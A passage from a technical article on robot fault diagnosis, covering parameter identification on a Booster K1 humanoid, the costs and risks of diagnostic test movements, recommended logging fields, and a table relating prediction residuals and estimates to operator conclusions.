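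The advantage was smaller on a real Booster K1 humanoid, where Shin and colleagues identified 60 motor and joint parameters using only the robot's own sensors. Their method reduced the error in predicting new motion by 14.4% from the nominal model, compared with 11.9% for ordinary commands and 10.0% for Sobanbabu and colleagues' method. The true parameters were unknown, so the test doesn't show how many aliases the movements resolved. Neither method can identify an effect that its simulator has no parameter for.

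These procedures are also too slow to use when an alarm occurs during a task. Sobanbabu and colleagues' method needs motion capture and runs offline. A simpler option is to record a few fixed movements on a healthy robot and repeat them after an alarm. Moving the legs in the air, as *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) does to fit its simulator, rules out ground contact as a possible cause but provides no evidence about floor friction. Standing still with a known load tests the payload estimate. It is nearly impossible to tell a 5-millisecond delay from reduced damping by moving the robot, since even a sharp reversal at 200 rad/s² changes the torque by only about 0.14 newton-metres. Comparing the timestamps of readings and commands is a better test for delay.

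Even a ten-second test every ten minutes interrupts the task and takes up 1.7% of the robot's time. Vigorous movements also use energy and can topple a robot that is already overloaded or standing on ice. Sobanbabu and colleagues penalized commands that made the simulated robot fall, but that simulation would not include a fault nobody has identified yet. A robot on stairs or carrying something fragile should finish or stop its task before it runs a test.

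### What to log and what to conclude

No published robot experiment appears to have tested the whole scheme. Researchers have separately tested prediction-error alarms, Hsiao and Weng's paired models, stationary force estimates and planned test movements on real robots. The evidence for a predictor that uses a latent estimate comes from Lee and colleagues' simulation. The four-way table, the example cases and the use of short tests to settle an alarm come only from the analysis.

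A useful log contains:

- joint readings, commands and their timestamps
- both residuals, with their signs, for each joint and each pair of supporting legs
- every estimate, its distance from the edge of its range and its most extreme recent value
- motor current or torque, torque use and any measured foot forces
- the known load, the date of the last test movements and every threshold reset

| Observation | What an operator can conclude | What to check next |
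|---|---|---|
| Only the fixed-reference residual is high | Something differs from nominal | Whether the estimate matches the known load |
| Adapted residual high, estimate ordinary | The estimate does not explain the motion | Sensors, delays, unfamiliar postures and differences between legs |
| Estimate at the edge, adapted residual low | The robot moves as it would near or beyond a training limit | Actual load, floor and motor torque |
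| Estimate at the edge, adapted residual high | Conditions are probably out of range, and the estimate's value is unreliable | Stop or reduce the load, then test |
| Torque use high | Little reserve remains, whatever the cause | Load, motor temperature and gait |
| No alarm | The movements so far have revealed no problem | Known-load and leg-swing tests at the next safe stop |
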